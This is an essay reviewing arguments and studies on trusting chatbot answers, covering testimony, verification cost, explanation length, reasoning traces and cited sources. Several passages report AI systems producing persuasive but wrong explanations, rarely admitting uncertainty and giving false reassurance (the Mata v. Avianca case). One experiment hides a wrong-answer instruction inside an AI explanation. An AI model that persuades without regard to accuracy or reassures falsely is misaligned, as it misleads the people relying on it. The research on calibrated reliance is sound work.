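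In the Monty Hall problem, the same observation can support different conclusions depending on how it was produced. A contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The host opens another door, shows her a goat, and offers to let her switch. If he knows where the car is and always shows a goat, switching wins two times in three. If he chose at random between the two remaining doors and happened to find a goat, switching wins half the time. She sees the same thing in both cases, so she needs to know how the host chose to work out her chances.

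Much of Benson-Tilsen's case concerns what people do when they assert something. People can't easily verify most of what others tell them, so they have to take it on trust. In return, a person who asserts something implies that she has good reason to believe it, that it is relevant, and that she will clarify it if asked. She also stakes part of her reputation, because others notice how often she is right, on which subjects and with what caveats, and adjust their trust in her. Someone who posts a chatbot's text as her own, and later shrugs off a mistake because it was only AI output, wants credit for the correct claims without being held responsible for the errors.

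Readers also want to be able to ask the writer for an example or a definition, or to ask which other possibilities she considered and what she is least sure of. If she never did the thinking, she can't tell them. They also won't see her views develop, because there is no one still thinking about the problem who might later correct the argument.

Claims should also be traceable to their source. Benson-Tilsen imagines that David decides to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness, not two. The same can easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose two friends tell the woman that her medicines interact. If they learned it from independent sources, each right 95% of the time, her estimate should rise from 20% to about 99%. If both asked the same chatbot, and it gave them the same answer for the same reasons,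 her estimate should rise only to 83%. She can't tell which applies unless they say where they heard it. Benson-Tilsen fears that unsourced text will pass for a consensus that nobody has checked.

His main concern, though, is the thought behind the words. Readers want to see how a writer thinks so that they can question her thinking, build on it, or find a common purpose with her. Even a clumsy or false statement can be valuable if the writer was struggling to express something true, because a reader may work out what she meant. He thinks a language model's text has no such struggle behind it and tends to repeat what others have already written. He also finds that people without a reason to show off will usually admit that they don't know something, while models' answers seldom include such an admission. When he asked models about reproductive biology, their summaries were often false, outdated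 or satisfyingly vague.

He argues against posting such text. If it contains something surprising that the person posting it hasn't investigated, they don't know that it is correct and shouldn't post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If it contains nothing surprising, he sees no reason to post it.

### What his readers objected

One commenter under the essay thought that language models were a distraction. He considers recent models more reliable than most people, though he thinks that is a very low bar, and he thinks that the worst failures of AI conversation also occur in human conversation. He would simply advise people to check dubious sources of any kind. A person's anonymous post has many of the same defects, since its writer has no reputation at risk. Benson-Tilsen concedes part of the objection, saying that he wrote the essay mainly about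 human discourse and used language models as the easiest contrast. The objection defeats any simple preference for human text, but it is weaker against his point about reputation, because a named person who is often wrong can become known for it.

Others objected that most text isn't purely human or purely artificial. Many kinds of collaboration fall between asking a model for a synonym and posting whatever it returns, and they often involve several rounds of revision. Benson-Tilsen allows for this by saying that his objection weakens as the person changes more of the text. Another reader pointed out that writing readable prose is a separate skill, so someone who has investigated a subject thoroughly may still write it up worse than a model would. The second part of the dilemma therefore doesn't always hold.

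A person can also check a model's text and adopt it. If someone posts a summary with a note saying that a model wrote it and that she has reviewed it closely and found it accurate, the note is her own testimony. Suppose the pharmacist checks the chatbot's explanation and repeats it to the woman at the counter. The woman now has the same words from a named professional who has staked her reputation on them, can answer questions, and would know if the explanation named the wrong enzyme.

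One reader complained that caring about the process behind a text makes personal attacks respectable. The earlier calculation suggests that a source's poor record is a fair reason to doubt an argument the reader can check only in part, but not one she can check completely.

Another commenter illustrated the difference with two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, and anyone can easily verify that it does. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other post collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a language model had produced both, the number would be just as valuable, but the stories would be worthless.

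Part of the reason is that readers can check the number but not the stories. The stories also depend on their source, because their point was that these men saw these things, and checking whether a story is plausible can't establish that. If a model happened to describe something that really happened to someone, its account still wouldn't be evidence that it happened. An answer about two drugs is somewhere in between. The woman can't check it as she could check the number, but the interaction is a fact about the drugs, so it doesn't matter if the source has never taken them.

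The LessWrong moderator who chose the essay for wider attention disagreed with its stronger claims about missing "mental elements", but thought most of its reasons would still hold as the models improved. That seems right for publishing. A more accurate model would make the posted text more likely to be true, but the person who posted it still couldn't explain it.

### Asking a chatbot is not publishing its text

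Benson-Tilsen criticizes people who publish AI text as though a person had written it. The woman who opens a chatbot knows she is talking to an AI and hasn't been misled about the author, so his reasons only partly apply to her.

A chatbot can have a track record, and in some ways it is easier to establish than a person's. Testers can ask the same model thousands of drug questions and count the mistakes, which would be impractical with a pharmacist. But the chatbot has nothing to lose. The company behind it may lose customers, but probably not over one wrong answer that the user never discovers. Reputation therefore still gives the user information about the source, but it puts less pressure on the source to be careful.

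She can ask the chatbot follow-up questions at any hour and may get useful replies, but these may be newly generated justifications rather than reports of what led to the first answer. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* also asked a follow-up question and got a false reassurance. Tracing the answer works better if the chatbot links to the manufacturer's leaflet, because she can then read the leaflet without relying on the chatbot. She has little reason to care about the thought behind the words, since she wants to know about two drugs, not to get to know the chatbot or pursue a project with it.

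### Witness, instrument or something else?

Philosophers disagree about what she has received when the chatbot answers "no". Most established theories of testimony exclude machines because they assume that machines have no intentions, that nobody can hold them to the norms of assertion, and that people can rely on them but can't trust them in the full sense. On some of these theories, a speaker who tells you something offers you a kind of guarantee, as people do when they make a promise. That is close to what Benson-Tilsen means by staking a reputation. The chatbot's "no" would then be correct but would come without a guarantee, and the woman would have to treat it as evidence.

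Anyone who defines testimony from the hearer's side, as Lackey partly does, can count the chatbot's answer as testimony. Non-reductionists would then let a first-time user who knows nothing about the chatbot's record believe the "no" straight away, unless she has a reason to doubt it. A user who has read about chatbots inventing court cases has such a reason, so the same correct answer doesn't justify belief for her until she finds out more about how often this chatbot is right about drugs.

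Others compare the answer to an instrument reading. Nobody asserts anything when a thermometer shows 38 degrees, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than lied. On this view, the first-time user needs to know something about the chatbot's record, or at least about chatbots of its kind, before she is entitled to believe it. Ignoring a correct reading also wrongs nobody, whereas refusing to believe a friend can insult them.

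The comparison with a thermometer suits a bare "no" better than the explanation about the liver enzyme. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can test it against a standard across the whole scale, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its error rate varies with the kind of question. A chatbot can also give reasons, which a thermometer never does. When the pharmacist reads the chatbot's explanation, she is following an argument, as she might in an unsigned article.

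A third proposal is to give AI output its own category, sometimes called "AI-testimony". Among other conditions, the output must state something that can be true or false, and no other human can have been directly involved in generating or delivering it. This approach doesn't require crediting the chatbot with intentions, and it allows for norms suited to AI, such as a duty on makers to measure and publish error rates. A wrong answer could then breach a standard even if nobody lied. But the new category doesn't by itself settle what a user needs before she may believe a correct answer. Its supporters still have to say whether the first-time user may accept the "no" or must look up the chatbot's record first.

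Whether the chatbot is a witness, an instrument or a third kind of source makes no difference for the pharmacist who can check every step, since an argument she has fully verified is equally good from any of them. It matters for the woman, mostly before she knows anything about the chatbot. Once she has good evidence that it is right about drugs 95% of the time, a non-reductionist, a reductionist and someone who thinks of the chatbot as a thermometer can all agree that she has reason to leave the second box closed.

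## Are long explanations harder to verify than short ones?

A pharmacist who can check every step of a chatbot's explanation doesn't need to know who wrote it. But checking takes effort, and chatbots often write several paragraphs where a sentence would do. People who complain about this usually worry both that a longer explanation takes more work to check, so more errors get past the reader, and that it makes readers more confident whether or not it is right.

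Checking an explanation and becoming surer of its conclusion can each happen without the other. If the chatbot gives the woman a full page about liver enzymes, she may become surer that her medicines interact without checking any of it. The pharmacist may check the same page for ten minutes, find every step correct, and be no surer than a two-line explanation would have made her.

### Checking every step

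Suppose a reader judges each step of an explanation correctly 98% of the time. If her mistakes on different steps are independent, the probability that she judges all *n* steps correctly is 0.98ⁿ. That is 90% for 5 steps, 74% for 15 and 36% for 50.

A reader who checks every step of a long explanation with the same care errs mainly by rejecting good explanations. If exactly one step is wrong, she catches it 98% of the time, whether there are 50 steps or 5. But she objects to at least one correct step in 64% of sound 50-step explanations, compared with 10% of sound 5-step ones. She can avoid much of this by rechecking any step she doubts, which takes more time.

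A longer explanation also has more steps that could be wrong. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong, and the reader never objects to a correct one. The table shows how likely the whole explanation is to be sound.

| | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone checks it | 95% | 61% |
| After it passes a reader who catches 98% of wrong steps | 99.9% | 99% |
| After it passes a reader who catches 50% of wrong steps | 98% | 78% |

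The careful reader can trust a long explanation that passes her check almost as much as a short one. Length does the most harm to careless readers, who have good reason to trust the long one less. It may also make people check less carefully, because they get tired or start to skim. If the careful reader's accuracy on each step falls from 98% to 95% after the first 20 steps of a 50-step explanation, she judges every step correctly only 14% of the time.

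The independence assumption can also fail when someone misunderstands a technical term, because she will probably misjudge every step that uses it. Her mistakes then cluster in a few explanations, so she gets through more than the predicted 36% of explanations without a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the conclusion depends on every step. That is true of a sum in which each line uses the line before, but many explanations offer several separate reasons. Suppose 15 steps form three separate arguments of 5 steps each, any one of which would be enough. If all three are sound, the 98% reader will accept at least one of them 99.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a single sound chain of 15 steps.

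### What a short explanation leaves out

So far the steps have all been the same size, but a short explanation is often short because the writer skipped steps, which the reader must fill in to check it. Suppose a writer compresses a 50-step explanation into 5 large steps, each covering ten of the original ones. Our reader judges ten small steps in a row correctly 82% of the time. If she judges a large step correctly less often than that, she is better off with the long version. At 70% per large step, for example, she judges all five correctly only 17% of the time, compared with 36% for the 50 small steps.

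If the chatbot only says "no", it gives no intermediate steps to check, so a pharmacist who doesn't remember this pair of drugs has to look it up. If the chatbot adds its explanation about the liver enzyme, she can check each part against what she knows about the drugs. She can probably check the longer answer faster.

A longer explanation can be easier to verify than a short one if it shows why the answer is right. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot survey of 23 people at a German university campus, which included a problem about maximising profit. A company can make at most 100 units of two products, and it can't make more than 20 more of product B than of product A. Many participants answered 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. Anyone can quickly check that this short answer stays within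 the limits, but it is harder to see that it isn't the best plan. Making 100 of A and none of B earns 5,000. A longer answer could explain that each unit of A earns 50 and each unit of B only 30, so replacing a unit of B with one of A always raises profit. A reader could then confirm at once that no plan earns more than 100 of A.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, argue that nobody can tell from an output's length how much work it will take to check. A brief reply may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. In their view, the time needed depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the reader knows, and what would follow from a mistake. A claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days. Their article is a commentary and contains no data,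 but it is hard to dispute that length is a poor guide to which of two answers on different subjects will take more work to check.

Length can still be a problem despite the objection, and Celik and Al-Hashimi themselves worry that AI can produce more connected material than a researcher can keep in mind. Their example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts while mathematicians were still working through the company's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if each of the 700 were easy to check, someone would still have to read them, and the same reader takes longer to get through more material of the same kind.

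The survey by Huemmer and colleagues fits the idea that difficulty matters more than length. Of the 22 people who answered the question, 19 said they could verify an AI's results on simple problems, 15 on difficult ones and 13 on complex ones. The share who said they could solve such problems themselves also fell, from 100% to 73% to 64%. People seem to lose the ability to check an answer at roughly the point where they can no longer find it themselves. But the sample is tiny, people were judging their own ability, and the survey didn't compare longer answers with shorter ones.

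### How many errors do readers catch?

A small experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined length more directly. In it, 24 professionals judged whether GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test were correct. One question asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each answer contained an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and was between 42 and 150 words long. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had introduced an error into the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged.

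Friedman and colleagues divided the answers into three groups by length and estimated how often participants judged them correctly. Their estimates imply that participants accepted the following shares of the answers.

| Length of answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

With short answers, participants couldn't tell right from wrong at all. They did best with medium answers and only a little better than chance with long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that there may be a "sweet spot" in length, but the evidence for it is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, so each group contained only a few, and one unusually obvious mistake could have produced the pattern. The 95% confidence intervals for spotting wrong answers also overlap, running from 13% to 42% for short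 answers, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long.

The longer and shorter answers also concerned different questions, so length wasn't the only thing that varied. The planted errors were unusual too, because the conclusion contradicted the analysis. A reader could catch them by comparing the two, without knowing anything about the subject. Some participants noticed this, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a chatbot makes a real mistake, it often writes an analysis that supports it. Friedman and colleagues didn't measure reading time, and they recommend that later experiments do so, with answers of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

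In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed 162 people as they checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some were single facts, such as where a study took place. Others were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding of the research. Participants were less accurate and less sure of their judgements on the lists and summaries.

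This fits the arithmetic, because a summary contains more claims that could be wrong. According to one correct summary, feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and increased chicks per hen by 130%. A reader has to confirm all three figures, but only one claim for a short answer such as "Scotland". Summaries are also harder to verify because the reader may have to gather evidence from several parts of the article, even if the summary is only five words long. Irons and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, and it can't separate the two reasons.

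Participants who had the full article took an average of 45.8 seconds to reach a correct judgement. Those who instead had another AI's explanation of why the detail was right or wrong took 25.4 seconds. Participants with the article had the most to read, but they caught more errors because they could use it to check the AI's answer independently.

The length of the source can therefore matter as much as the length of the answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people looked for information in videos, some with help from an AI. When the AI gave deceptive answers, people using it took 1.5% longer than those without it if the video was short, but finished 24.1% faster if the video was long. The experimenters suspect that some participants distrusted the answers and spent time verifying them. If so, more people probably did this when they could watch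 the whole video again quickly. Checking a chatbot's one-sentence claim about a 90-minute lecture may mean watching the lecture.

Layout also affects how well people can verify an explanation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems, most with four to seven steps. Some participants read the steps as ordinary text, while others saw them one at a time with coloured highlights, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with arrows. People who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors and spent 64.7 seconds on each problem, while those who used the diagram detected 85.6% and spent 57.9 seconds. The diagram group was faster even though it saw the same number of steps and a summary of the problem as well.

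*HoT* (2025) reports a similar reduction. In an experiment with 63 students, highlighting the key facts in an AI's reasoning cut the time they took to check it by almost a quarter. The words stayed the same, so checking time depends on more than length.

The 73.5% figure also suggests that 98% was generous. Zhou and colleagues told participants to look for errors in short solutions to school problems, yet those who read ordinary text still missed about one in four. Someone who asks a chatbot about her medicines has more at stake than these participants, but she usually has no reason to think that a particular answer contains a mistake.

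### Longer answers make people more confident

The best evidence on confidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. Some participants judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and the rest judged answers from a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty for the models, which answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

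In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models produced by default. In the second, the other 179 read explanations that differed in length and in how confident they sounded. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence of about 9 words such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Explanations of each length expressed one of three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure), which made nine kinds of explanation.

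Participants were most confident in the AI's answers when it said it was sure and least confident when it said it wasn't. The length of the explanation had a separate effect. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in those with short explanations than in those without reasons. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 25 times more probable if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they didn't. For short explanations compared with no reasons, the factor was over 100.

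The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure whether the extra text helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose someone rates two correct answers at 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones at 80% and 60%. The correct answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs, so her AUC is 0.75. A person who always rates correct answers above wrong ones scores 1, and a person who guesses scores about 0.5.

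Adding five points to all four of these ratings would leave her AUC at 0.75. She would be more confident in every answer but no better at telling which ones were right. The second experiment had a similar result, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the data were about four times more probable if there was no real difference than if there was one. Reading a hundred words of reasons made people more confident but did not detectably help them recognise correct answers.

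Both figures are low partly because of the experiment's design. Each question appeared about equally often with each level of stated confidence, so participants couldn't use "I am sure" to judge whether an answer was right. In the first experiment, which used the models' usual explanations, the AUC was a little higher, at 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better on the same questions, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Most of the information in the models' calculations about which answers were likely to be wrong therefore didn't reach the reader.

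Longer explanations might have helped people who knew more about the subject. One physics question asked what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation gave that answer but falsely claimed that velocity is conserved in collisions. Its long explanation included the correct reason, which is that carts stuck together must move together. A physics teacher would reject the first explanation and accept the second, but most participants lacked that kind of knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right on 33% of questions, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

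The researchers told participants who judged trivia answers not to look them up, and those with multiple-choice questions had to rely on their own knowledge and the AI's response. The experiment measured how confident people were, and how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, without outside sources. It didn't measure how much work it takes to verify a long answer, or how many errors people would find if they could search for each claim. The models are also old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and their longer explanations may contain more useful information, but readers may still treat length as a sign of quality.

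### Why length is persuasive

A chatbot can write a hundred words about a wrong answer as easily as about a correct one. Detail is better evidence of knowledge among people, because someone who can explain a subject at length often knows more about it than someone who can't. In the second experiment, participants saw the same answers with long explanations, short ones or none, so length had no connection with accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues think participants processed the text superficially and used its length as a cue.

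The extra confidence may help someone who trusts a reliable chatbot too little. But the participants in the first experiment already overestimated the models' accuracy, so longer explanations would probably make people like them overestimate it even more.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the way companies train chatbots may make the chatbots' explanations too convincing. Companies show people several responses, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so the model may learn to write them whether or not they help anyone spot a mistake. The experiments didn't test this.

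Another study shows that people may read little of a longer explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made an initial choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. The AI was a simple prediction system, not a chatbot. Some participants got no explanation. Others saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, presented through highlighting, a bar chart or written text with the same content.

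People who got the text took about four times as long to make their final decision as those who got no explanation, compared with about three times for the bar chart and twice for the highlighting. Text readers were also the most likely to switch when the AI disagreed with their first choice. But taking longer and switching more often didn't reliably improve their judgement. Among people with no experience of AI, text readers switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 73% where it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations increased reliance largely on wrong predictions.

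Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers first assumed that these people weren't taking the task seriously, but their performance was about as good as that of participants in an earlier laboratory study. For everyone who missed the instruction, the AI had agreed with their initial choice. Across the experiment, people spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. If the woman already suspects that her two medicines don't mix, she may hardly check an explanation that tells her so, however long it is.

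## Which explanations help people tell correct answers from wrong ones?

Some explanations do help people catch mistakes, even if longer ones mostly make people more confident. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer.

A simple way to measure how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones is to subtract the percentage of wrong answers they accept from the percentage of correct answers they accept. An explanation helps if it increases this difference. If it raises both percentages equally, it has only made people more willing to accept answers.

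### A maze and a film review

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", a person has to search the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. That takes much less work than finding a path, which may mean exploring every dead end. The check works no matter how the AI found the path.

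In a second example, an AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the phrases that most influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can't discover the mistake from the highlighted phrases alone. To check the answer, she has to read the whole review, as she would have done without the AI.

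Highlighting works much better for a question like where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. So whether readers can check an explanation depends on the question as well as on the type of explanation.

Some explanations allow only a partial check. If the path the AI draws runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but the answer may still be right because the maze may have another path. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that drawing the path to one exit wouldn't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. Even then, the user would have to trust the AI that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

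An explanation that people can check is useful even if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld describe a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80% right by herself. Her AI gets only 10% right, but she can always tell when it is right. She accepts its answer in those cases and sorts the rest herself, so she gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

To support their thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

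This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and it isn't always obvious where an experiment belongs. Two of the tasks involved multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written explanations. Fok and Weld classed the interactive one, where the explanations helped, as allowing verification, and the other, where they didn't help, as not allowing it. They may well be right about both, but if we judge whether people could check an explanation by whether it helped them, no experiment could count against the thesis.

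Many researchers have instead tried to make explanations faithful, so that they describe how the AI really reached its answer. Faithful explanations can help people understand an AI without helping them judge its answers. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and were told to predict its answer to a slightly different one, whatever they themselves thought the answer was. They predicted better when they also saw the robot's explanation. Suppose a model answers that a cheetah could outrun a car because cheetahs reach 150 miles per hour. A reader can predict that it will give the same answer about a faster car without knowing that the figure is far too high.

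### When people bother to check

An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. Many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A person can follow the AI, do the task alone, or check the AI's answer, and tends to choose whichever seems most worthwhile.

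In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people answered questions about a passage and had to read the AI's explanation too if they wanted to use it. In another, they guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients with calories that they would have had to guess and add up. These explanations saved hardly any effort, so it isn't surprising that many people simply followed the AI.

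Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five maze experiments with 731 people. When the mazes were easy, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them. When the mazes were harder, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted even fewer when the explanations were easier to understand. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced how often people accepted wrong ones. In the last experiment, people put a higher price on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard mazes.

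Overreliance means accepting the AI's wrong answers, so it could also fall because people became suspicious of all its answers. That seems unlikely here, since someone who has traced a valid path to the exit has no reason to reject it. Fok and Weld also count this work as one of five successes. So the drawn paths seem to have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The same account suggests that people will check less as chatbots improve. Suppose the woman can check each answer against a leaflet in two minutes. With the coin-toss chatbot, she would find a mistake every four minutes on average. With the chatbot that is right 95% of the time, she would find one every 40 minutes. If that chatbot quoted the relevant sentence from the leaflet, she could check each answer in 15 seconds and find a mistake every five minutes. She may sensibly decide that finding a mistake is not worth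 40 minutes when her questions are about film stars, but is well worth five minutes when they are about medicines.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Chatbots rarely give explanations as easy to check as a path through a maze. Many newer models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces and summaries with other kinds of explanation.

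The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight problems, and four of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

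Each of the five groups had 25 participants. The first group saw only the problem and an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be wrong.

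In the table, accuracy is the share of all judgements that were right. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who guessed would score about 50% on both.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
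| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept correct and wrong answers alike. They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

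The paper's own figures don't support this conclusion about traces. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. The figures vary slightly between the paper's tables, and its accuracy figures imply that people accepted roughly 53% of wrong answers with the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 58% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with the two-sided one. On either set of figures, the trace hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted.

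People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 6 points when they saw only the answer, and by 21 points when they also saw either the trace or the two-sided explanation. The two explanation groups therefore told correct answers from wrong ones equally well, and their accuracy was the same, but they differed in how readily they accepted answers. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the two-sided explanation accepted as many answers, but more of them were correct. Those who saw the trace accepted more answers, and nearly all the extra ones were correct.

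The persuasion claim fits the one-sided explanation better, since people who saw it accepted 4 points more of the wrong answers. But they also accepted 14 points more of the correct ones, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than people with no explanation. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, yet false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They suggest that these people knew too little to judge an answer by itself. That is plausible, but it would mean the explanations helped.

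All of these comparisons are uncertain because the groups were small, with each judging only about 100 wrong answers. The 7-point difference in wrong answers accepted between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The largest effect, the 15-point rise in correct answers accepted with the trace, has a margin of about 13 points. These margins are probably too small, because they treat one person's eight judgements as if they came from eight different people. The experiment doesn't establish which kind of explanation is best, or show convincingly that any of them is better than none.

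Participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They found the trace helpful for 56.5% of the problems and the one-sided explanation helpful for 83.0%, even though another model had written the one-sided explanation afterwards.

The published percentages imply that when people found the trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones. So nearly all of their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones came from cases where they found the trace unhelpful. A trace may contain hesitations and muddled steps that a polished explanation would leave out, and perhaps these made people more cautious. But people were asked whether the trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, so some may have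 called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

This gives some support to the worry about persuasion. How clear a trace seemed to a participant was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, and companies that replace traces with neat summaries may be removing useful signs of error. People who saw summaries were slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than people who saw full traces, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

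The two-sided explanation may also be less informative than it sounds. The researchers asked a model why each answer might be wrong, so it had to give reasons even when the answer was right. In their published example, the AI solved an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer were possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd, but the AI hadn't made any of them. A reader who could check for each mistake might find this list useful, but other readers would learn only that such mistakes are possible.

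People's own knowledge also seems to have mattered. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 57% with the two-sided explanation and 59% with the trace. When they said they knew the solution at once, they judged 80% correctly with only the answer and 64% with the trace. Some of these groups must have been very small, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who can solve the problem can already check the answer herself, and a long trace may only distract her from doing so.

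An explanation can help people tell correct answers from wrong ones and still leave them less accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time instead of 50%, and people still accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers. They would judge 72% of the answers correctly with the trace, 66% with the two-sided explanation and 59% with no explanation. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right 90% of the time. People would probably accept more answers from a better AI, but they would need to discriminate much better than these participants did before rejecting any answers made them more accurate.

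### Sources and contradictions

A chatbot can also link to the pages that support its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, and they looked for sources to check its claims.

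The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were correct and others were wrong, and they came with an explanation, clickable sources, both, or neither. Each participant saw every combination.

Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources therefore helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, while explanations at least partly just made people more willing to accept what they read. With either an explanation or sources, people were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

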